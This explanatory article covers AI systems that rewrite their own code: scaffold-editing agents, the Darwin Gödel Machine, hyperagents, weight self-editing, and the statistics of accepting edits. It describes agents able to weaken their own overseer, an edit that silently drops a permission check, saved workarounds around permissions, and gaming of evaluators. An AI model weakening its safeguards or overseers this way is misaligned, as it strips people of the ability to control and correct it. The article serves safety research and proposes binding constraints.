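# AI systems that rewrite their own code: what this requires and how safety constraints can be made to hold

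## What does it mean for an AI system to modify its own code?

A self-modifying AI system changes the program it runs on, tests the changed version, and keeps the better version. This was mainly a theoretical subject for decades, but language models can now write and debug software well enough to do it in practice. Most of the systems that do it are coding agents, which use a language model to read files, run commands and edit code until a task is done. A coding agent is itself a set of code files, so it can apply its programming skills to its own code as well as to other people's software. This makes safety difficult, because a rule meant to restrain the system may be in the same code that the system can rewrite.

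### What there is to change

The term "AI system" loosely covers several pieces of software. The central one is the language model, a file of numbers called weights, usually billions of them. The file does nothing on its own, so serving software loads it onto processors, feeds in text, carries out the arithmetic and returns more text. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is ordinary program code that writes the model's instructions, keeps its memory and decides when a task is over. It also connects the model to tools, which are small programs for jobs like searching files or running tests. Separate training code produced the weights from data before anybody used the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the arrangement as an equation in which an agent equals a language model plus a harness.

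A scaffold can be very small. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts from 49 lines of Python containing a few sentences of instructions, one tool for running commands, and a loop that calls the model, executes any tool calls it returns, and stops when there are none. Production scaffolds do more. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions. One of them matters a lot for safety, because the scaffold is the easiest layer to edit and often contains the sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, along with the agent's permissions, approval steps and logs.

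Weights differ from the code around them because a processor executes code but only reads weights, roughly as a music player reads a recording. An engineer who changes one line of a scaffold has a fair idea of what the change will do. Hardly anyone can predict the effect of changing a single weight, because none of the billions of numbers has a meaning one could look up. Useful changes to weights come from training, in which code repeatedly adjusts the numbers using examples. A system that edits its training code therefore changes its future weights only indirectly. The edit has no effect on the running model, and matters only once someone does a new training run and deploys the resulting weights.

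An edit to the scaffold takes effect the next time the program starts, which helps explain why so much recent work concentrates there. Wei and colleagues add that it saves the cost of retraining, that it works on models which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, and that people can read and compare versions of instructions and code. The gains can be large. In one set of results that they report, the small model GPT-5.4-nano went from about 30% to about 78% on a test of spreadsheet tasks after revisions to its scaffold and its written procedures, with the weights untouched. The much stronger GPT-5.5 scored 37% with the setup it started from. (With the same revisions it reached 86%, so the weights still counted for something.)

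It is uncertain how far an AI system can improve by rewriting its scaffold without new weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a self-improving agent as a pair (W, C) of frozen weights W and changeable code C, and assumes that each W has a best quality, V\*(W), that no scaffold can exceed. On that assumption, the gains from rewriting the scaffold eventually level off, and further progress requires a new W. The ceiling is plausible, but nobody has measured where it lies for a current model. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that revises the scaffold until the gains run out and then updates the weights.

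### Three forms of self-modification

Self-modifying programs are old and mostly unremarkable. A just-in-time compiler, like those in web browsers, translates a program into faster machine instructions while the program runs. The Linux kernel patches its own instructions at startup to suit the processor. In both cases, a programmer decided beforehand what would change and when, and the changed code should do the same job faster. When a coding agent edits itself, its language model reads the code and writes a change that no programmer specified, often to make the agent behave differently. The change may not help, so each one has to be checked. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would have required a proof that a change was useful, while systems built on language models mostly rely on tests.

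The most direct form of self-modification is a patch to a running program. Gödel Agent, one of the systems Xu reviews, edits its own logic at run time. The new code takes effect mid-task, so no one can examine a finished version first unless the designers add a pause. Other agents write a successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) rewrite their own code bases, and the rewritten copy can start as a separate program. This leaves the old version intact for comparison and for rollback, which means returning to it after a failure. Agents can also modify themselves by writing new tools. Live-SWE-agent starts a task with only a command line and writes more tools as it works. This changes the agent little if it discards the tools afterwards, but any tools it keeps become part of its code, along with any faults they contain.

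AI systems often write code without modifying themselves. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate changes to the agent from changes to whatever the agent is working on. Repairing a customer's website is the second kind of change, and they put AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, in the same category. Wei and colleagues set two conditions. The system must use feedback from its own runs to build or choose revisions and remain able to do so again, and a later run must load the revisions it accepted. A new policy for what the agent remembers can qualify, but a log that merely grows longer doesn't.

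### One edit, from proposal to deployment

The self-modification loop, or simply the loop, is the repeated cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and then running or discarding the result. For example, suppose a coding agent has a tool that searches files for a phrase. The agent's logs show that it often searches the same large folder forty times in one task, reading every file from disk each time.

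The proposer is the part that suggests changes. Here it is the agent's own language model, working under different instructions. It reads the logs and rewrites the search tool to keep a cache, a stored copy of earlier results that the tool checks before reading the disk again. The rewritten agent is the candidate, and the version still running is the incumbent. The evaluator, which consists of tests and scoring code, runs both versions on the same 50 tasks. The incumbent solves 30, while the candidate solves 31 and takes a third less time.

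The gate is the rule for accepting or rejecting a candidate based on its score. Here it admits any candidate that solves at least as many tasks as the incumbent in less time, so the cached version passes. The archive stores this version with its results, and would probably have done so even if it had failed, since a rejected version can still be a good starting point for a later edit. Wei and colleagues likewise distinguish archiving a candidate, which keeps it available for further search, from adopting it, which puts it to work. Deployment then replaces the old agent with the new one, and the next round begins from there.

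Xu writes the last step as a formula with two cases, as do Zhou and colleagues. If H is the current version, H′ the candidate and G the gate's verdict, the next version is H′ if G = 1, and H otherwise. The formula doesn't guarantee improvement, which depends on what the gate checks. Xu's gate checks that the edit stayed inside the scaffold, changed something besides the agent's notes, kept within a limit on new lines, and left a program that can complete a run with a mock model. It doesn't require a better score, and one of the four models Xu tried, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended with a scaffold that scored lower than the original 49-line one.

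Designers also have to decide which code the proposer can change (the editable part) and which it cannot (the protected part). Xu protects only the interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. Wei and colleagues also protect the final assessment, so a candidate may revise its own internal checks but not the scoring used to judge it.

The cache could have a flaw. The old search tool checked on every search whether the agent had permission to read the folder. The new one checks only the first time and then answers from the stored copy, so it keeps returning text from a folder that an administrator has since closed. None of the fifty tasks withdraws a permission partway through, so the evaluator records a faster agent and no loss, and the gate accepts the edit. Nobody intended to weaken a safeguard, and the edit looks like routine tuning in the list of changes.

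### Recursive self-improvement

The cache makes the agent quicker at its tasks. Because the same agent also proposes the next edit, it may become slightly better at that too. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each version is also better at producing the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this emphasis to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that the system's capacity to improve grow as well as its performance at tasks. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", and point out that a fixed improver can produce better and better agents without getting any better itself.

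The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument doesn't require a program to edit its own files. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts an AI that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement, even if the gains soon stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) extends the term to a whole research operation in which people, AI agents and automated evaluators each do part of the work. An AI company whose models help build their successors is a larger, less visible case than a single coding agent's loop.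 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (mid-2026) that a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy did not yet exist and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Many researchers count this among the catastrophic risks from AI. The writer behind the newsletter The Attack Surface interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent dangers. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writes that the worry is the loss of human control, since an AI becoming able to improve itself does no harm on its own.

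When an AI system modifies its own code, it is in part changing the starting point for its later work. A bad edit can therefore outlast an ordinary bad output, which ends with the conversation. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on the records of that work may learn to do the same. Gong and colleagues concede that the safety studies they draw on do not necessarily show risks accumulating in this way.

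Speed also matters, because a loop can produce far more edits in a day than the handful that people can review with care. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Requiring human approval may help less than it seems to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, worries that the approver will stop understanding the changes but approve them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail who sees an opaque "high-risk" label and is unlikely to go against it.

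The cached search tool shows a risk peculiar to self-modification. The change removed a safeguard because the safeguard was a few lines of the code being revised. The same could happen to a log, a sandbox setting or the evaluator. A fault in the evaluator would be worse than most because it would affect the choice of every later version.

### Documented and binding constraints

A driver can ignore a speed-limit sign and drive as fast as the car can go. A speed governor set to the same limit is a device in the vehicle that cuts the power at that speed, whatever the driver wants.

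A documented constraint is a rule in an instruction, a policy or a report that nothing in the loop enforces. For example, the proposer's instructions might say "Never weaken a permission check". The model may well follow that rule nearly always, but the loop would still have accepted the cached search tool, because its flaw was a side effect that the model could have overlooked in good faith. A binding constraint is a rule that the loop's machinery enforces, so that a change which breaks it does not run. For the search tool, that could be a test in the gate which opens a folder, searches it, withdraws the permission, searches again, and rejects any candidate that still returns text. Gong and colleagues recommend something close to this, which is to build security checks into the selection of candidates.

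A driver with the right tools can remove a governor. Similarly, a test in the gate constrains changes only while it is in the protected part, where the proposer cannot edit it. A governor also responds only to speed, and a test detects only the failures it checks for. If the permission test had searched the folder only once, the flawed cache would have passed.

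## What does a system need before it can rewrite itself, and what has been built?

A program that rewrites itself needs access to its own source files, a way to run the edited version, and enough programming skill not to break itself. It also needs an evaluator, a record of earlier versions, and a computing budget. Researchers have built several systems with all six. Most of them edit only the scaffold and leave the language model unchanged.

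### The six requirements

To access its own source, a system mostly needs the right file permissions. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that could open and overwrite files, run shell commands, and use these abilities to edit its own Python code. An earlier system, ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), used a fixed agent to rewrite one function of a second agent, whereas in SICA a single agent both solved the tasks and edited the code. SICA could edit a very broad range of its code, including its overseer, a separate language-model process that checked on the agent every 30 seconds and could cancel a run that had got stuck or strayed from its task. A later version of SICA could therefore have weakened its own overseer.

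The system also has to run what it writes. A faulty edit can make it crash, hang or delete files, so designers usually test new versions in a sandbox. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) guarded against hanging in two ways. Their instructions for planning an edit forbid a common form of endless loop, and their sandbox stops any run that exceeds a time limit. The instruction is a documented constraint that the model can ignore, but the time limit is binding, so an endless loop wastes only the time up to the limit.

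Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, showed how sharply the result depends on programming skill. STOP starts from an "improver", a short program that takes another program, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is a program too, so it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model, Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û is an improver's score, the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of practice problems. The main task was to work out which bits in a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. The average score rose over the first rounds with GPT-4 as L, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral because a poor edit produced a worse improver, which then made the next edit.

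GPT-4 came up with several well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five problems that weren't used to develop it. On one of these, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. Zelikman and colleagues didn't consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself didn't change.

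Without an automatic evaluator, a person has to judge every change. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give the example of EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb. It owed much of its success to its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. SICA replaces the user with a formula:

U = 0.5 × p + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, c/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, t/300))

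In this formula, p is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, c is the cost in dollars and t is the time in seconds. A run that exceeds the time limit has its U halved. With these weights, an agent that solved every problem but spent nearly $10 and nearly 300 seconds on each would score barely more than 0.5, about the same as an agent that immediately gave up on every problem.

An archive of past versions lets the loop recover from a bad change. In each round of SICA, the best agent so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and makes it. Over 15 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 17% to 53%, measured on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The rise was uneven, and the last four rounds scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. Some of that variation is chance, because 50 tasks is a small sample. But a loop that kept only its latest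 version would have had to continue from the agent that scored 27%.

Robeyns and colleagues traced the gains to practical changes, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. They found little improvement on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on these tests, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. They suspect the scaffold interrupted a model that already reasoned well by itself.

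Their 15 rounds cost about $7,000 in language model fees. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so if all 80 new agents in that run had taken all 60 tasks, testing alone would have cost about $28,000.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Gödel machine would have needed proofs that Zhang and colleagues considered impossible to produce in practice, so they used coding tests instead. They added Darwin to their system's name because it keeps many variants, including some that score poorly, and can make new ones from any of them.

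A run begins with one coding agent. Its language model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, stays frozen, so only the scaffold can change. The agent has one tool that runs shell commands and another that views and writes files. The second tool can only write whole files, so the agent has to write out an entire file to change one line with it. The starting setup is deliberately basic, to leave plenty of room for improvement.

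Each round starts by choosing a parent from the archive. The chance of selection rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If an agent's score is a (from 0 to 1) and it has n working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent scoring 20%. The draw therefore favours high-scoring agents until they have many working children, after which weaker agents become more likely to be selected. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

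Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses why the parent failed a task. It receives the parent's code and the full record of the task, including the hidden tests and their results. It then proposes one improvement, written as a feature request. Showing o1 the hidden tests could have led to agents with the answers written into their code. However, the prompt asks for improvements that don't depend on any particular task, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they inspected the logs and edits by hand.

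The parent then carries out the request like any other programming job, except that the code is its own. The edited copy is the child. It first attempts ten tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the top two of the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. This reserves most of the testing for the agents most likely to be good.

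A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, so about half were excluded. The agent cannot change the tests or the code that chooses parents and manages the archive.

### How much of the gain came from self-improvement?

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark is a better measure of the improvement because the search picks the winner from many agents on the same few tasks, so the winner's score on those tasks usually includes a little luck that doesn't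 carry over to others.

A human engineer might have made the same improvements. The agent learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which of them mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
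| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad edit hampered every later version, and the score hardly improved. Always choosing the best agent, as SICA does, worked better but still fell well short of the full system. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench winner, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a search that always chose the top scorer might have abandoned that line.

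The version most informative about recursive self-improvement is the one in which the original agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves even as its children get better at programming. This version still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so about 19 of the 30 points gained didn't depend on a better editor. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents make better edits. So is the drop in the share of working children, from 51.3% to 32.5%, when the original agent did all the editing.

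That 11-point difference is less certain than it looks. The full run cost more than twice as much as either of the reduced runs that Zhang and colleagues priced, at about $10,000 each, so the versions had the same number of rounds but not the same spending. The SWE-bench comparison also seems to rest on one run of each version. Zhang and colleagues did repeat the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the overall gain is repeatable.

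They also tested whether the improvements would work elsewhere. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against 20.0% for the original. When the language model was swapped for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, the same swap gave 35.6% for the original agent and 36.8% for the improved one, which is hardly any improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot agent seems to have adapted mostly to the weaknesses of the model it was developed with.

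### A successor with newer models

The models in these experiments are long out of date, and SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong agents well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a simple agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Before any self-modification, that agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, well above the 50.0% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached at the end of its run. The 2025 results are still useful for comparing versions of a loop, but they are little help in estimating how good such an agent could be today.

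The Mendel Gödel Machine can base each edit on more evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which plans an edit from one failed task. It's hard to tell from a single failure whether the agent is at fault or the task was just awkward. The newer system can also compare one agent's work on two tasks. If the same mistake appears in both, the agent's code is the more likely cause. Or it can compare two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task, then ask the unsuccessful agent to adopt whatever helped the other. The archive already holds records of this work, so the comparisons need no additional tests.

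Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an intermediate design that chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. Both systems had 200 evaluations and 24 edits. On SWE-bench, the older design rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the newer one to 78.3%. That difference is three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The Polyglot result is more convincing. The older design rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and the newer one to 93.2%. Removing either type of comparison lowered the newer system's Polyglot score to between 74% and 80%.

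The agent developed on Polyglot also improved on two harder benchmarks without further editing. Its score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a version of SWE-bench in other programming languages. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent fell to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few repeated runs. They add that good evidence doesn't guarantee a good edit, because the language model still has to identify what went wrong.

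### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

All of these systems assume that an agent that gets better at coding tests also gets better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption openly in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. It is plausible because self-modification is a coding task. But self-modification also involves deciding what to change, and the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves that to o1 and a fixed prompt, so the agent's progress can't improve that step.

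Outside programming, getting better at a task doesn't necessarily make an agent better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at editing code. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the earlier system, therefore puts two agents into one editable program, called a hyperagent. The task agent does whatever job it is given, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own part of it. The archive and the choice of parents work much as they did in the earlier system. The meta agent starts with essentially one sentence of instructions, telling it to modify any part of the code.

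Zhang and colleagues tried this in four areas. The first was coding, where their system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine even though they had not tailored it to coding. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The second was predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The third was writing reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. They reserved the fourth, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, to test whether the system's improvements would transfer to a new area.

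On unseen test papers, the hyperagent's accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent scored 0% because it failed to give its answers in the required format. An intermediate agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so accepting nearly everything gets about half of them right. Judgement therefore improved by closer to 20 points than to 71. In robotics, the hyperagent was trained on walking and tested on getting the robot's body as high as possible. Its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from a standard reward for height. The hyperagent's rewards nearly always produced a robot that jumps, while the standard reward produces one that stands tall.

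The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of zero in both areas. After Zhang and colleagues rewrote its fixed diagnosis prompt by hand for each area, the system scored 59% on papers and 0.348 in robotics. The hyperagent's scores were higher, but not by a statistically significant margin. Its advantage was needing no such manual rewriting.

The transfer test is the most interesting part, because it tries to measure the ability to improve separately from ability at the task. Zhang and colleagues freeze a meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents in an unfamiliar area. Its score, which they call imp@50, is the test result of the best new agent minus that of the starting agent:

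imp@50 = max score(A′) − score(A)

A is the starting task agent, and A′ ranges over A and its descendants. In practice, the best descendant is chosen using a separate validation set. On mathematics grading, the original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0 over five runs. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also scored 0.0, while hyperagents previously developed on tasks involving papers and robots reached 0.630.

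Zhang and colleagues transferred the two halves of the program separately to find out which was responsible. The meta agent alone gave 0.620 and the task agent alone gave 0.100. The program had mainly carried over its way of making edits. In the earlier runs, the meta agents had written tools that nobody had asked for. Some tracked scores across versions, and others kept notes on what had worked and why. One set of notes recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions and that the next version should correct for this.

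This is good evidence that a system can improve its own procedure for making improvements, but the effect may be mostly a head start. Here too, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.630 came from fixing that. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience improved sooner, but the 0.640 they reached was not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by those starting from scratch.

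A hyperagent can't edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the selection of parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. In a side experiment, however, they let hyperagents edit parent selection, starting from purely random choice. The hyperagents soon reinvented textbook methods for balancing promising parents against neglected ones, and the average score on paper and robot tasks rose from 0.428 to 0.491. The hand-written rule scored 0.532, but none of these differences is significant.

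Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the cause and propose letting both change along with the agent. That might well restart progress, but the evaluator would no longer be in the protected part.

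### Retraining the model inside the loop

In all the systems so far, the language model stays frozen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its own model, but left this for later because training is expensive and would have complicated the experiment. Others have since built parts of this process.

*SIA*, from the startup Hexo Labs, goes furthest in combining the two types of change. A supervising agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full logs of a second agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The supervisor then either rewrites the second agent's scaffold or retrains its model, in which case it also picks the training algorithm. The retraining uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

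One test was to sort descriptions of Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. Changes to the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, mostly by building and tuning a conventional text classifier. When progress stalled, the supervisor switched to retraining the model, and accuracy reached 70.1%. This last gain may be smaller on new cases, because the training reward came from running the model's programs on the same test cases used for the final score. Retraining also added to the gains from scaffold changes in the other two tests, which were speeding up code for graphics processors and cleaning up noisy genetic data.

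*SIA* isn't recursive, however, because the supervisor never changes. Autoresearch, a type of loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2026, isn't recursive either. An agent changes some training code, runs the training job and keeps the change if the resulting model scores better, but the code trains a different model from the one editing it. *Rehearse* (2026), which keeps the agent's weights and source code fixed in such a loop, describes a problem that could also affect self-modifying systems. As successes accumulate, the agent's judgement about what to try next becomes more confident and less reliable.

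Some systems change the weights of the model that makes the decisions. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) reviews several of them. SEAL writes its own training examples and chooses some of the training settings, and a fixed procedure then does the training. MetaRSI proposes LoRA training recipes, but only from a limited range. In both cases, people wrote the code that carries out the training.

Useful changes to a model's weights usually come from training, but in November 2026 researchers let models edit their weights directly, without training. *Recursive Self-Editing* presents a system in which a model writes a program to alter its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a 27-billion-parameter model that does something similar and checks every edit by testing the model with and without it.

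The edits are small so far. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that carries out tasks in an environment looked for patterns in its own internal activity and used one to alter a single layer of its model. The edit changed how its replies began and reduced runs of wasted steps, so it finished more tasks at lower cost. Only the largest of four model sizes, again with 27 billion parameters, found an edit that held up, similar to the gap between GPT-4 and the weaker models in STOP. People can still read, test and undo an edit like this one. But the edited model also makes the next edit, so the language model in these systems has moved from the protected part to the editable part.

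## How can the loop tell an improvement from a better score?

A self-modification loop keeps a change when the score goes up, but the score can go up without the agent getting better. The rise may be luck, which designers can control with more tests, fresh tests and a stricter rule for accepting changes. It may also come from faults in the tests, which are harder to deal with because the loop is likely to find more of them the longer it searches for higher scores.

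### Selection by luck

Suppose a loop produces 80 candidates and none of the edits makes any difference, so each candidate would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. The evaluator runs each one on 60 tasks. This is like tossing a coin 60 times, and the share of heads has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from 50%) of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. Most candidates score between 43% and 57%, but the best one does much better. The highest of 80 random results is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the middle, which is nearly 16 points here. The loop would seem to have improved its agent from 50% to about 66% when nothing had changed.

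One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine was about this size. Its 30-point gain is too large to be luck of this kind, but rival systems often differ by only a few points on 60 tasks, which luck could explain.

The evaluator can detect a lucky winner by testing it on new tasks. Its expected score on them is 50% again, and with 500 tasks the standard error is only 2.2 points. This works only if the loop doesn't use the new tasks to choose among candidates. If all 80 candidates take the 500-task test and the loop keeps the top scorer, the winner will again look better than it is, this time by about 5 points.

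The gate can also require a candidate to beat the incumbent by a margin larger than chance would usually produce. The table shows the effect of this requirement if the incumbent's true ability is 50%.

| To pass, a candidate must solve | Chance that at least one of 80 useless candidates passes | Chance that a candidate with a true ability of 60% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 60 tasks (no margin) | almost 100% | 93% |
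| 36 of 60 (10-point margin) | almost 100% | 56% |
| 42 of 60 (20-point margin) | 10% | 7% |
| 285 of 500 (7-point margin) | 8% | 92% |

On 60 tasks, a margin strict enough to reject the lucky candidates also rejects nearly all the good ones. With 500 tasks, a margin can reject the lucky candidates and still accept the good ones, but testing all 80 candidates this way would cost over $230,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of about $350 for 60 tasks. It's much cheaper to test all 80 on 60 tasks and give only the leaders the 500-task test. Several leaders should get the longer test, because a single candidate of 60% ability among 79 of 50% would come first on the 60 tasks only about one time in five.

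Some loops screen on even fewer tasks. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a candidate must solve four of ten preliminary tasks to reach the full evaluation. A candidate that would solve half of such tasks in the long run fails this screen about one time in six, and one that would solve 30% passes about one time in three. The screen still saves a lot of money when most edits are bad. In a typical run of the hyperagent system, about 5% of the 40 candidates passed.

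Luck also affects later rounds. If the loop records the lucky winner's 66% as the score to beat, a later candidate with a true ability of 60% will usually look worse. To avoid this, the evaluator can retest the incumbent alongside each candidate on the same new tasks.

### The learnability boundary

With a fixed list of 80 candidates, one can calculate how much luck to allow for. A loop that keeps running has no such list, because each accepted edit changes what later edits can produce. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when test results can still support a guarantee.

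The guarantee comes from learning theory, where it is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A learner sees some examples and picks a rule from a family of possible rules. With enough examples, its choice will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the family, whatever source the cases come from. This holds only if the family has limited capacity. The usual measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can fit under every possible labeling. If a family can fit any labels on 20 examples, a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence that the chosen rule is right.

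Wang, Dorchen and Jin give the example of an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. For each number x, it computes a polynomial of degree at most d and assigns the class by the sign of the result. A polynomial of degree 1 can split the line once, and one of degree 2 can split it twice. In general, a polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, so the capacity is d + 1.

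The agent can modify itself in two ways. It can switch to another training method from a fixed menu, which changes how it searches for a polynomial but not which polynomials it can find. It can also raise the degree by one. This adds new polynomials and keeps all the old ones, so the best available fit to the data never gets worse and often gets better. An agent that accepts every edit that improves its fit can keep raising the degree until it has memorised its data. With 20 examples, degree 19 is enough to fit every one, including any mislabelled ones. Capping the degree according to the amount of data prevents this.

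The general theorem is that the PAC guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K

where G contains every rule in every family that the agent could reach by following its own way of accepting edits. If the capacity of G is finite, classical theory gives a number of examples that is enough for any source of data. If it's infinite, no number is enough, because for any number there is some source of data that would mislead the agent.

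Capping each version's capacity separately is not enough. A program that always applies one fixed rule has zero capacity, but the family of all such programs has infinite capacity, so an agent that can choose freely among them can fit anything. If the agent can choose among only 80 fixed programs, their joint capacity is at most log₂ 80, or about 6.

### The two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate with two conditions. The first is a margin on a validation set, which is a set of tasks kept apart from training:

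candidate's error ≤ incumbent's error − (2ε + τ)

The second is that everything the candidate could learn must lie inside a family fixed in advance, with capacity at most K. Here τ is the real improvement that the designers want from each edit, and ε is the most by which luck is likely to distort the measured error of any rule in that family. The rule subtracts ε twice because the incumbent may look worse than it is while the candidate looks better. Apart from a constant factor,

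ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation tasks and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

Under this rule, each accepted edit very probably lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error of 50% and the best rule in the family has an error of 20%, a τ of 2 points allows at most 15 edits. The loop can reuse one validation set throughout, provided that the designers fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at it. This works because ε already allows for the rule in the family whose validation error falls furthest below its true error by chance.

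The rule needs a lot of data. If K is 10, δ is 5% and the constant factor is 1, keeping 2ε to 10 points would take about 5,200 tasks. With 60 tasks, 2ε would be 93 points and no edit could pass.

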